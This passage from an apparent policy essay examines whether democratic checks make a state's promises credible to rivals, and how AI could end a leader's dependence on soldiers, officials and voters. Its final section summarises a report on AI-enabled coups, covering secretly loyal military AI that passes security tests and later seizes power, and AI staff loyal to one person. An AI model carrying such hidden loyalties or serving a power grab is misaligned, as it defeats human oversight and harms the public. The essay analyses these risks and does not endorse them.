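Generals can also make an attack politically harder for a leader by opposing it in public. Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013), in *Listening to the Generals*, surveyed 5,500 American adults in the summer of 2012 and told some of them what senior officers thought about using force abroad. Hearing that officers were opposed lowered support for using force by 7 percentage points, and hearing that they approved raised it by 3. The effect was strongest among Republicans, so a Republican president would have particular reason to worry about it. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) ran later experiments with nearly 12,000 completed interviews and concluded more cautiously, in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, that senior officers can "nudge" opinion under certain conditions.

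Another seven points might still be enough to deter the leader. If the 12-point penalty for a broken promise in Levy and colleagues' experiment corresponds to the political penalty of 5 in the illustrative model, another 7 points would raise the model's penalty to about 8, above the 6.25 needed for deterrence when the legislature and courts have no time to act. The comparison is loose because one study measured support for using force and the other measured approval of the president.

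The researchers also told the survey respondents what the generals thought, but serving officers rarely oppose a president's plans so plainly. In February 2003 the Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told senators that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The deputy defence secretary publicly dismissed the estimate within days, and the invasion began the next month. Officers may have more influence in private, if a leader changes a plan to keep them from criticizing it.

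A leader can also use generals to win support, as Levy and colleagues' result on military experts suggests. Golby and colleagues warn that their findings could lead politicians to seek endorsements from officers and so politicize the military. They would still prefer more frequent public questioning of officers by Congress to keeping officers quiet. Such hearings would help a rival only if Congress held them before the attack.

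### Why civilian control requires obedience

Officers independent enough to stop a war may also start one. In September 1931, Japanese army officers in Manchuria blew up a stretch of railway, blamed the Chinese, and used the explosion as an excuse to seize the region without orders from Tokyo. Japan had promised in a 1922 treaty to respect China's territory, and while the army kept advancing, Japanese diplomats told the League of Nations that the troops would withdraw. China would have been safer if these officers had been more obedient to their government.

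American generals and officials have also obstructed restraint. In March 1951 President Harry Truman was preparing to propose talks on ending the Korean War when General Douglas MacArthur issued a statement belittling China's army and hinting at a wider war. The statement wrecked the proposal, and Truman dismissed MacArthur the following month. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs urged President John F. Kennedy to bomb and invade Cuba. He settled the crisis partly by promising not to invade, and he could make that promise because the generals obeyed him. In 2020 James Jeffrey, the American envoy for Syria, admitted that officials had obscured from their own leaders how many American troops remained there after Trump ordered a withdrawal.

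Officers are not consistently more warlike than civilians. In a study of American decisions in the Cold War, the political scientist Richard Betts found that military advisers were generally no more eager than civilian ones to intervene, but wanted to use more force once an intervention had begun. Similarly, Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi found that the United States started fewer disputes when more veterans held government office, but used more force in those it did start.

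The danger to a rival comes mainly from officers who can act alone. Officers who can only say no can, at worst, fail to stop an attack or refuse a withdrawal. Even a limited right to refuse troubles defenders of civilian control, because voters didn't elect the generals and can't remove them. Dan Driscoll, then the civilian head of the Army, testified about the firing of the Army's top general that civilian leaders "get to pick the leaders that they want", as PBS reported.

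### The dispute over illegal orders

On 18 November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democrats in Congress released a video addressed to soldiers and intelligence officers. "Our laws are clear: you can refuse illegal orders," Kelly said, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US appeals court weighs Pentagon bid to punish Senator Mark Kelly*. The lawmakers gave no examples in the video, but they released it amid criticism of the strikes on suspected drug boats and the use of the National Guard in American cities. Trump called their behaviour seditious and punishable by death.

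On 5 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, sent Kelly a letter of censure and began proceedings that could have cut Kelly's retirement rank and pay. Hegseth's lawyers relied on a 1974 Supreme Court ruling that upheld the conviction of Howard Levy, an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to disobey orders to go to Vietnam. At the appeal hearing in May, the judges doubted that the cases were alike. Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026) reports that one judge noted that Kelly had never urged anyone to disobey a lawful order, and that the Naval Academy teaches the duty to refuse illegal ones. Mountain Media News' *Whether Sen. Mark Kelly advised ‘disobedience’ to service members argued* reports that even the government's lawyer accepted that an instructor could teach that duty.

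A federal judge had already blocked the punishment on 12 February, holding that it probably violated Kelly's freedom of speech. That order was still in force in mid-September, with the government's appeal pending, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026). A serving officer who made the same video would have far weaker protection than Kelly, a retired officer who sits in the Senate, because Howard Levy's case still applies to serving officers.

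### Removals since 2025

In February 2025 Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Brown, and Hegseth removed the head of the Navy and the second-ranking Air Force general. Star Tribune's *Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation* (2025) counted at least two dozen generals and admirals whom Hegseth had fired or sidelined in nine months, which it called unprecedented in recent decades. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, Hegseth fired the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George. Driscoll resigned at the end of August. Their departures left the Army without a Senate-confirmed civilian or military head, according to Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026).

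Hegseth's figures are confusing. He said on 30 September that the military had fired 10 percent of its generals and admirals and cut another 10 percent of their posts. Ya Libnan's *Pentagon’s Hegseth says 20 % of US generals who did not fit* (2026) compared this with the Pentagon's count, which had risen from 831 in May 2025 to 851 in July 2026. The posts may still be cut, since El Cronista's *The ‘Pentagon purge’ explained* reports that Hegseth has ordered the military to eliminate 20 percent of them by 1 January 2027. It also reports that about two dozen senior leaders have already been forced out, which would be roughly 3 percent of the total.

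The posts matter more to a rival than the percentage, because many of these officers would be among the first to see a plan of attack. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying that he didn't want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. The officer who directs planning for the Joint Chiefs helps draft the plans that go to the president. Hegseth forced out one holder of that post in October 2025 and fired his successor, Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, a year later, while Trump was considering new strikes on Iran. The Pentagon accused Sylvia of leaking secrets about the war and referred the case to the Justice Department. If he did leak, he was punished for using one of the few ways an officer can expose a plan. Even if he didn't, other officers still have reason to avoid journalists.

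The removals don't show that the new officers would obey an order that the old ones would have refused. The administration has rarely given reasons for them. According to El Cronista, some officers reportedly lost their jobs for disagreeing with Hegseth, including over the use of troops in American cities, and others for past work on diversity programmes or ties to Milley. James McPherson, a retired rear admiral, pointed out in an interview carried by OPB that the law lets civilian leaders reject candidates for promotion, but he objected to the lack of explanation, which leaves officers to guess that politics was the reason. Some Republican senators have also objected, but the Senate has not stopped the removals. Susan Collins said that the cuts seemed "targeted on ideology", according to RadarOnline's *'It Disturbs Me'* (2026).

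Civilian officials have lost protection as well. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government departments, including the one at the Pentagon. In February 2026 the administration finished a rule that would let it move about 50,000 career officials into jobs that are much less protected against dismissal. In 2025 the director of national intelligence removed the two heads of the National Intelligence Council after its analysts contradicted the administration's claims about Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. That August Hegseth fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had doubted how much damage the June strikes did to Iran's nuclear programme. Such officials can make it harder for a leader to invent the "new information" that made voters forgive a broken promise in Levy and colleagues' survey.

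A small change in each person's willingness to object can greatly change the chance that an order is stopped. In the earlier example of fourteen people, if fear of dismissal cut each person's chance of stopping an order from 5 to 2 percent, the order would fail about a quarter of the time instead of half. A foreign government can count the officers who have left, but it can only guess how the remaining ones would respond to an order, and they may not know themselves until they receive it. A leader who could hand their work to machines would no longer have to guess whether they would obey.

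## Do other states trust democracies more?

Foreign governments can't watch a leader argue with her generals, and they see only part of her dealings with the legislature, so they have to guess whether anyone would stop her from breaking a promise. A rival may attack when she would have kept her promise if it underestimates the checks on her, or disarm when it shouldn't if it overestimates them.

A leader who breaks a promise can face an audience cost at home and a reputation cost abroad, if other governments stop believing her country. Democracy mainly affects the audience cost, which reassures a rival only if the rival expects voters to impose it.

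### Allies

Alliances provide the best record of kept and broken promises, because governments write down the terms and wars test them. Brett Ashley Leeds found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that governments honoured their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time. They were more likely to break a treaty if the balance of power or their own political institutions had changed since they signed it. Dictatorships broke treaties more often than democracies did, and major powers more often than minor ones. A leading state's strength would therefore make it look less reliable, even if being a democracy made it look more so. A sudden lead from AI would also shift the balance of power, a change associated with broken treaties.

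Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in 2004, when they looked at whether allies actually intervened in wars and found democracies less reliable. They argue that this is because organized groups have an advantage in shaping policy, which most voters won't make the effort to follow, and because elections regularly bring in governments with different supporters to please. They think democracies gain the most from formal treaties because their informal commitments are weak, which gives a rival another reason to prefer a treaty to a promise made in a speech.

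Part of the disagreement may come from what democracies promise. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds studied alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003. Alliances among democracies were more likely to oblige members to consult each other in a crisis, rather than commit them in advance to fight. The argument is that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking their word, so they are careful to promise what they can deliver.

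An invented example shows how this could produce both results. Suppose a democracy has ten alliances that are tested by war. Six require it to consult and four require it to fight, and it does exactly what each requires. A dictatorship also has ten such alliances, all of which require it to fight, and it fights in seven. The democracy keeps its promises in every case and the dictatorship in 70 percent. But if the measure is how often each state fights, the democracy's rate is 40 percent and the dictatorship's is still 70.

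In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman doubt that democracy itself explains why democracies sometimes look reliable. Democracy affects conflict, but conflict also affects which countries become democratic. When they modelled how states develop, they found that democracies were no more reliable allies than other states. They also found that alliances formed during conflicts were particularly unreliable, which suggests that promises a leading state makes during a crisis may also be unreliable.

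Allies do seem to act on a belief that democracies are dependable. States with democratic allies tend to spend less on their own weapons, and a non-democratic ally doesn't have the same effect. But these states believe that a democracy will fight for them, and an American reputation for defending Japan doesn't reassure China about American restraint.

### Threats by democracies and dictatorships

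The other large body of evidence is about threats. Schultz's finding that states were less likely to resist a democracy seemed to show that foreigners take democracies' threats more seriously. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that such results came from treating all dictatorships alike. A leader can be punished at home for backing down, she reasoned, wherever some group has the means and the motive to remove him and foreigners can see that it does. The Soviet leadership after Stalin was such a group, and it removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after the plotters won over the secret police, which he did not control. Saddam Hussein ran Iraq's intelligence services himself and filled high offices with relatives and loyalists, so nobody around him could do the same.

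Weeks used disputes from 1946 to 1999 to estimate how often a target would respond with military action to different kinds of government, controlling for factors such as relative power and shared borders.

| Government that starts the dispute | Estimated chance that the target resists |
| --- | --- |
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party dictatorship | about 27% |
| Monarchy in which the royal family shares power | about 27% |
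| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personal dictatorship | 48% |

The gap between established democracies and military regimes is small enough to be chance. The gap between democracies and personal dictatorships is not.

By this reasoning, a rival judging a leader's promise should ask who could remove her, and whether she controls the security services and the appointments of the people who might try. Xi Jinping has ended the term limit on China's presidency and purged much of the high command, so foreigners have less reason than before to think the Communist Party could remove him. An American president still faces elections and Congress, but recent dismissals of officers and officials have moved appointments toward the pattern Weeks associates with weaker accountability.

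Her estimates use the same measure as Schultz's. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) argue that this measure is poor. The standard lists of disputes contain few successful threats by democracies, and many entries involve no threat at all. If one country's navy seizes another's fishing boat and the second country does nothing, the lists record the second country as a target that did not resist, though nobody had demanded anything of it. Using data on actual threats, Downes and Sechser found that democracies were no more successful than other states.

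Potter and Baum think the answer depends on the democracy. In 35 years of military disputes, they found that democratic threats gained credibility only where a country had both a robust opposition and widespread media. Voters can't punish a blunder they never hear about, and an opposition helps little if nobody can read or watch what it says. A foreign government that accepted this would have to look at a country's media and parties before deciding how much it mattered that the country was a democracy.

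These findings mostly undercut the idea that foreigners find democratic threats unusually believable. Nothing in the data shows that states whose threats frighten people less find it easier to reassure them, though this is possible. *Ballots and Blackmail* finds that pairs of democracies are significantly less likely than other pairs of states to threaten one another, but this gives China and Russia no reason to expect restraint from democracies.

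### Experiments on promises

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested what makes a promise believable. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers. China threatens trouble for American forces in the region if the United States refuses, and promises peaceful relations if it agrees. The study varied whether respondents read that China or the United States was the stronger military power in the region, and whether they read that China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or had later pressed for more.

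Respondents rated how much they believed the promise on a five-point scale. Chinese superiority lowered the rating by about 0.2 points, and a record of keeping the bargain with Vietnam raised it by about 0.35, so the promise was slightly more believable from a stronger China with a good record than from a weaker China with a bad one. Consistent with the assurance dilemma, the superiority that lowered belief in China's promise raised belief in its threat by about 0.4 points. The good record did not weaken the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand.

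A good record would help a leading state less than these numbers suggest. The superiority in the scenario was regional, and China would still have had to live with a powerful United States afterward. Cebul and colleagues argue that a good record reassures people because it is evidence of limited aims and because the state has something to lose by damaging it. Only the fear of that loss could ease a commitment problem, and that fear fades once a state no longer needs anyone's trust.

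Their historical example is Otto von Bismarck, who annexed no Austrian territory after defeating Austria in 1866 and later used treaties to reassure Germany's neighbours. For about two decades he kept France and Russia from allying against Germany. Voters could not remove Bismarck, but the emperor could, and he did so in 1890. The new government let Germany's secret treaty with Russia lapse, and France and Russia became allies within four years. A powerful state with little democracy had reassured its rivals, but its promises turned out to depend on one man staying in office.

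Makito Takei measured more directly how much breaking a promise of peace damages a country's reputation. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up at some point in the 2030s. Half also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. That reminder cut the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan the drop was 5 points, too small to distinguish confidently from zero. Because every respondent read about a build-up, the comparison separates the effect of the broken promise from that of the aggressive behaviour, which the story about Vietnam did not.

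If other countries react the same way, the leading state's allies would largely forgive a broken promise and its rivals would not. Even the rivals' distrust may have little practical effect, because the reminder made Americans believe China less but did not clearly make them less willing to work with its government. Takei also did not test whether fear of such losses makes a promise more believable beforehand.

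Takei's next experiment examined audience costs from the adversary's point of view. For *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) recruited 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Respondents read a story set in 2035 in which Country A objects to an American military base in a neighbouring country. Its leader either threatens to remove the base by force and then does nothing, or makes no threat. Some respondents read that Country A had an elected government and others that a dictator ruled it. The researchers also varied Country A's location, military strength and motives, so that "dictatorship" would not simply make people picture a hostile country in the Middle East.

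Respondents then guessed whether the people of Country A approved of their leader. The empty threat lowered expected approval by 28.6 points, so Americans thought that a foreign leader loses support at home for backing down. But they expected a dictator to lose 30.0 points and an elected leader to lose 27.1, a difference well within chance. The threat also raised the share of respondents who expected an attack, by 23.7 points for the dictatorship and 21.8 for the democracy, again with no reliable difference.

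The democratic advantage depends on foreigners recognizing it, and these respondents did not, although they live in a democracy and know how elections work. They judged threats, not promises of peace. Citizens of an authoritarian state might judge American leaders differently, but there isn't much reason to expect them to be more impressed. Takei and colleagues point to historical work suggesting that Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics in the Cuban missile crisis, even though Kennedy had announced his blockade on television. They also cite Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs about an adversary than on its signals.

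### Libya and the lesson North Korea drew

Cebul and colleagues recount that Qaddafi had repeatedly asked for the assurances that persuaded him to disarm. He announced his decision in December 2003, and the next month American aircraft flew out the most sensitive equipment. Libya got much of what it had bargained for. The United States lifted most sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

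In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Qaddafi, and his forces moved to crush them. The UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians on 17 March, and the bombing began two days later. In mid-April the American, British and French leaders wrote jointly that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Qaddafi in power. Rebels killed him in October.

Whether this broke the promise depends on what the promise covered, and Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States "arguably" reneged. Western governments could say that they rewarded Libya for disarming and never promised to let Qaddafi kill his own citizens. But that distinction would not much reassure a ruler deciding whether to disarm.

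Democratic checks did little to protect Qaddafi. George W. Bush had given the American assurance and Barack Obama ordered the attack, so Obama broke no promise of his own. In Britain, whose government had helped to negotiate the disarmament, the House of Commons backed the intervention by 557 votes to 13. Members were thinking about the people of Benghazi, a rebel city that Qaddafi's troops were approaching. Voters and legislators who would have objected to conquering Libya supported rescuing Libyans. A democracy's promise to a dictator is therefore fragile even when made in good faith, because what he does at home can turn its public against him.

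Three days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry called the disarmament of Libya an invasion tactic, in which the West had used talk of security guarantees and better relations to take away the country's defences. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, made a similar point that month. After a nuclear test in January 2016, North Korean state media again cited Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi as rulers who gave up nuclear programmes and were then destroyed.

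The Libyan case may have confirmed a decision that North Korea had already made. North Korea argued after the 2003 invasion of Iraq that accepting inspections invites war, and it tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. Its government has an obvious interest in giving a respectable reason for keeping the bomb. Libya might not have been safe in 2011 even if it had kept its nuclear programme, which in 2003 was years away from producing a weapon.

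The comparison with Libya still did damage in 2018, when Donald Trump was preparing to meet Kim Jong Un. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya's disarmament as the model for North Korea's. Bolton was referring to Muammar Gaddafi's agreement to disarm in 2003, but North Korea took the comparison as a reference to his overthrow and death in 2011. Trump said that the model would not apply if Kim made a deal, but that without one North Korea could expect to be decimated as Libya had been. Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning, a North Korean official insulted him, and Trump briefly cancelled the meeting. When the two leaders did meet in June, Trump promised security guarantees, but North Korea kept its weapons.

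### When the next president disagrees

Elections help make leaders keep their promises, but they also bring in successors who never made those promises. This matters less if the parties broadly agree on foreign policy. In a 2025 book, the political scientist Rachel Myrick argued that democracies have had an advantage in keeping their policies stable, sending believable signals to adversaries and being reliable partners, and that extreme polarization is eroding these advantages.

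Polarization could make a long promise much less likely to last. The party in the White House changed in six of the nine American presidential elections from 1992 to 2024. If that rate continues, and a new party in power has a 10 percent chance of breaking a given promise of its predecessor, the promise has about a 7 percent chance of ending at each election and a 71 percent chance of surviving five elections, or twenty years. If polarization raises the new party's chance of breaking the promise to 60 percent, the promise's chance of surviving twenty years falls to 8 percent.

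A new president can reverse a predecessor's commitments, as Cuba found in January 2025. On the 14th, Joe Biden announced that he would remove it from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, and Cuba said that it would release 553 prisoners. Six days later Donald Trump took office and reversed the decision.

Polarization also makes the opposition a worse source of information. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that the government is planning to break its promise. If the opposition raises the alarm 90 percent of the time when there is such a plan and 20 percent of the time when there isn't, its silence should lower the rival's estimate to about 11 percent. A polarized opposition might raise the alarm 80 percent of the time even when there is no plan. Its silence would then lower the estimate only to about 33 percent, and it would rarely be silent.

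Polarization could also weaken audience costs if voters forgive whatever their own side does. However, in the survey after the 2016 election, Republicans did not forgive Trump's empty threat.

Despite all this, a promise can survive many elections if it is easy for the state to keep. Kennedy's 1962 promise not to invade Cuba was never a treaty, and Congress never voted on it, but none of the next nine presidents sent an army there. Soviet protection may explain the first three decades. Cuba was nearly defenceless after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the promise probably lasted because no president wanted the island enough to fight for it.

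Dictators stay in power longer than presidents, so a rival can at least expect to keep dealing with the same person. Bismarck's fall shows the risk of relying on that. A rival also finds it even harder to predict who will succeed a dictator than who will win the next American election.

### How Beijing and Moscow read American checks

Chinese and Russian leaders often mention American legislatures, officials and elections, but seldom as a reason to trust American promises. They more often complain that such checks prevent presidents from keeping their word.

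In September 2016 the American secretary of state, John Kerry, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, agreed on a ceasefire in Syria. The deal required the Pentagon to share intelligence with Russia, which it was openly reluctant to do. A week later American-led aircraft bombed Syrian soldiers, which Washington called a mistake, and the ceasefire collapsed. Lavrov said the American military did not seem to listen much to its commander in chief. The following month Vladimir Putin said his personal agreements with Obama had produced no results because people in Washington were determined to obstruct them. In 2017 he told the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that presidents come and go, but men in dark suits explain to each new one how things are done.

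Putin has also argued that American law doesn't bind presidents firmly enough. In December 2021, when Russia was demanding written guarantees that NATO would not expand, he said that even legally binding guarantees would be unreliable, because the United States easily leaves treaties that no longer suit it. Two months later he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, violating Russia's 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders. A leader preparing a war has reason to describe the other side's promises as worthless, so his speeches are weak evidence of what he believed, although his complaint about treaties was accurate.

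China's longest-running dispute over an American promise concerns Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to the island. On 2 September 1992, President George H. W. Bush announced the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan. He was speaking at the Texas factory that made them, two months before an election he was losing. American officials cited a 1979 law in which Congress had provided for Taiwan's defence. In Beijing's view, American voters and Congress had undone a president's written commitment.

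When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi planned to visit Taiwan in 2022, the Biden administration explained that Congress is independent and that the president could not forbid the trip. Chinese officials replied that Congress is part of the American government and must respect its commitments. This is a reasonable reading of international law, which holds a state responsible for all its branches. But it is an awkward position for China, which might one day want Congress to stop a president from attacking.

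Openness has not always persuaded China either. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington apologized and said its targeters had used outdated maps. The CIA's director testified to Congress about the errors, and the agency later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China's government rejected the explanation, and many Chinese people still believe the attack was deliberate.

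Distrust of this kind often starts from a belief about American aims that domestic checks would not change. Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of the United States, wrote in a 2012 paper with the American scholar Kenneth Lieberthal that people in China see American democracy promotion as a way to sabotage Communist Party rule. A Chinese official who holds this view would think American voters and legislators share that hostile aim, so their power over the president would not reassure him.

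China's leaders have also given more weight to American actions than to American words. Cebul and colleagues cite Thomas Christensen's study of Mao Zedong's Korean War telegrams. When American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao concluded that the United States was bent on aggression and dismissed its later promises of restraint. China entered the war that month.

### Trust in the United States now

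Foreigners' confidence in the American president changes sharply when one president replaces another, even though the Constitution stays the same. This suggests that their confidence does not rest mainly on American institutions. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked people abroad for years whether they trust the president to do the right thing in world affairs. In the median country, 64 percent did in the last years of Obama's presidency and 22 percent did after Trump took office in 2017. When Biden succeeded Trump in 2021, the figure rose from 17 to 75 percent across twelve countries. In spring 2025, with Trump back in office, it was 34 percent across twenty-four countries. The countries differ from survey to survey, but that does not explain swings of forty or fifty points.

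These figures can't show that people abroad ignore American institutions altogether, because the question was about the president. They also come mostly from allies and friendly states, and Pew did not survey China or Russia in 2025. The latest figures predate the American attacks on Venezuela and Iran.

In 2025 Pew also asked people to name their country's most important ally and its greatest threat. In Canada, which Trump had repeatedly proposed annexing, 55 percent named the United States as the most important ally and 59 percent named it as the greatest threat, so some Canadians must have given both answers. They apparently thought the United States would defend Canada against other countries, but were much less sure it would leave Canada alone.

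## How could AI end a government's dependence on soldiers, officials and voters?

Any protection that democratic checks give a rival depends on people. A leader needs soldiers to fight, officials to plan and administer, and voters to pay for her policies and keep her in office. AI could reduce her need for all three. Machines could do the work of soldiers and officials. Voters might not object to a war in which none of their own soldiers died, and a government that could manage without their labour, taxes and military service might not care if they objected. Some of this is already happening, but the most alarming parts are predictions about AI systems that nobody has built.

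### An army that obeys one person

Anyone who attempts a coup today has to persuade other people to take part, and enough of them may refuse, as the Soviet commandos did in August 1991. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that AI more capable than humans would remove this obstacle. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

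- A head of government or a military leader could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that person.
- The people who run an AI project could build in a secret loyalty to themselves. Military robots might pass every security test, serve normally, and later carry out a coup.
- A few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves, and use its skill at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking to gain power until a coup was within reach.

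Their report is about power at home, and breaking a promise to another country would require less obedience from the machines. A coup is illegal, so it would need machines that follow one person's orders against the law, but an attack on a foreign state is often legal at home and would need only machines that carry out every lawful order. A rival could therefore lose the protection it gets from the leading state's dependence on human soldiers, even if nobody tampered with the machines and the leading state remained a democracy.

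If AI did the work of ten of the fourteen people in the earlier example, the chance that the remaining people would stop an order would fall from half to about 19 percent, and the leader could choose which four to keep.

Engineers could also build machines that refuse certain orders more dependably than people do. Human soldiers often obey unlawful orders, so such machines might be a stronger check than the soldiers they replaced. But the government decides what to buy, and a leader who expects to give orders the machines would refuse has little reason to ask for this feature.

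### What autonomous weapons can do in late 2026

For decades, some weapons have been able to choose and attack targets by themselves. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980 to defend ships, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without further orders. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that only doctrine and policy keep some current weapons from acting fully autonomously.

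These weapons do narrow jobs, though. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, nobody has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal, plan its own route, find the target and choose how to strike it. Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, yet a typical strike with a single small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Most drones also need a constant link to their operator and fail if the enemy jams it. So far, drones have done more to take soldiers out of danger than to replace them. Both armies still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and a drone crew can still refuse a mission.

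The United States plans to go further. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a concept, with a plan due by October 2027, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army wants autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and reconnaissance systems in service by the 2028 fiscal year. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the 2027 budget request was about $54 billion, 240 times as much.

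In April 2026 the Pentagon also made unannounced changes to its guidance on choosing targets. The new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The guidance doesn't contradict this, because it describes what planners expect in the future. But foreign governments could read about the change only because Bloomberg's reporters had seen the document.

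Requiring human approval may not achieve much if the human has no time to think. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied this account and said its analysts examine every target independently.

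### What American policy requires

American policy does not require a person to approve every strike. The main document is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human input. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

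The main safeguard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, is that senior officials must review each weapon before its development and again before its deployment, unless it is exempt, as Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* explains. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships are among those exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). An official said in 2023 that the process had started but that he couldn't discuss much of it because it was classified. A foreign government therefore can't tell how strict the reviews are.

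The directive requires weapons to work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow someone to stop them and withstand enemy tampering, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's letter to Hegseth (Gallego (2026)). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* reports that commanders must also follow the law of war when using them (Garamone (2023)). A weapon could meet all these conditions and still carry out an attack that the country had promised never to make.

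Gallego was worried that the Pentagon would rush its revision of the directive. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set new policy on AI for the military and intelligence agencies and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Gallego's six questions concerned friendly fire, enemy manipulation, civilians and allies, but not whose orders the weapons would follow. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. CSIS wants the revised definition to include the software that assigns targets to many weapons at once, which would bring more of the decision to kill under review. But the directive is internal policy, so a defence secretary can loosen it without asking Congress.

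As machines take over military work, the companies that supply them may gain some of soldiers' current power to refuse. The American AI company Anthropic tried to use that power when Hegseth instructed the Pentagon in January 2026 to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the company that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented.

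The June memorandum strengthened the government's position. Agencies must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. They must also ensure that no supplier can disable or change a system in use without federal knowledge and approval, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government. Few governments would let a company switch off their weapons during a war. But under this rule, a company that learned of a plan to betray a rival could only refuse to sell more systems, not stop the ones it had already sold. Anthropic's safeguards also would not have protected a rival from an attack in which people approved the strikes.

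### Doing without officials

Much official work is reading, writing and sorting information, which a government could automate without robots. The military has gone furthest with targeting. Its Maven Smart System is software that combines intelligence and helps to pick targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco reported that an Army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people to match a targeting team of about 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon made Maven a formal long-term programme in March 2026, according to CSIS.

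If 2,000 people knew of a government's plan to attack a country it had promised to leave alone, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86 percent. With 20 people, it would be about 2 percent. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only a guide. Twenty people are also much easier to choose, watch and keep loyal than 2,000.

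AI could also remove the main drawback of secrecy. Yoder and Spaniel argue that a plan known to few people is hard to carry out well, but a leader with capable AI could give it the whole plan and tell almost nobody. Officials who object would be easier to dismiss, because AI could do their work.

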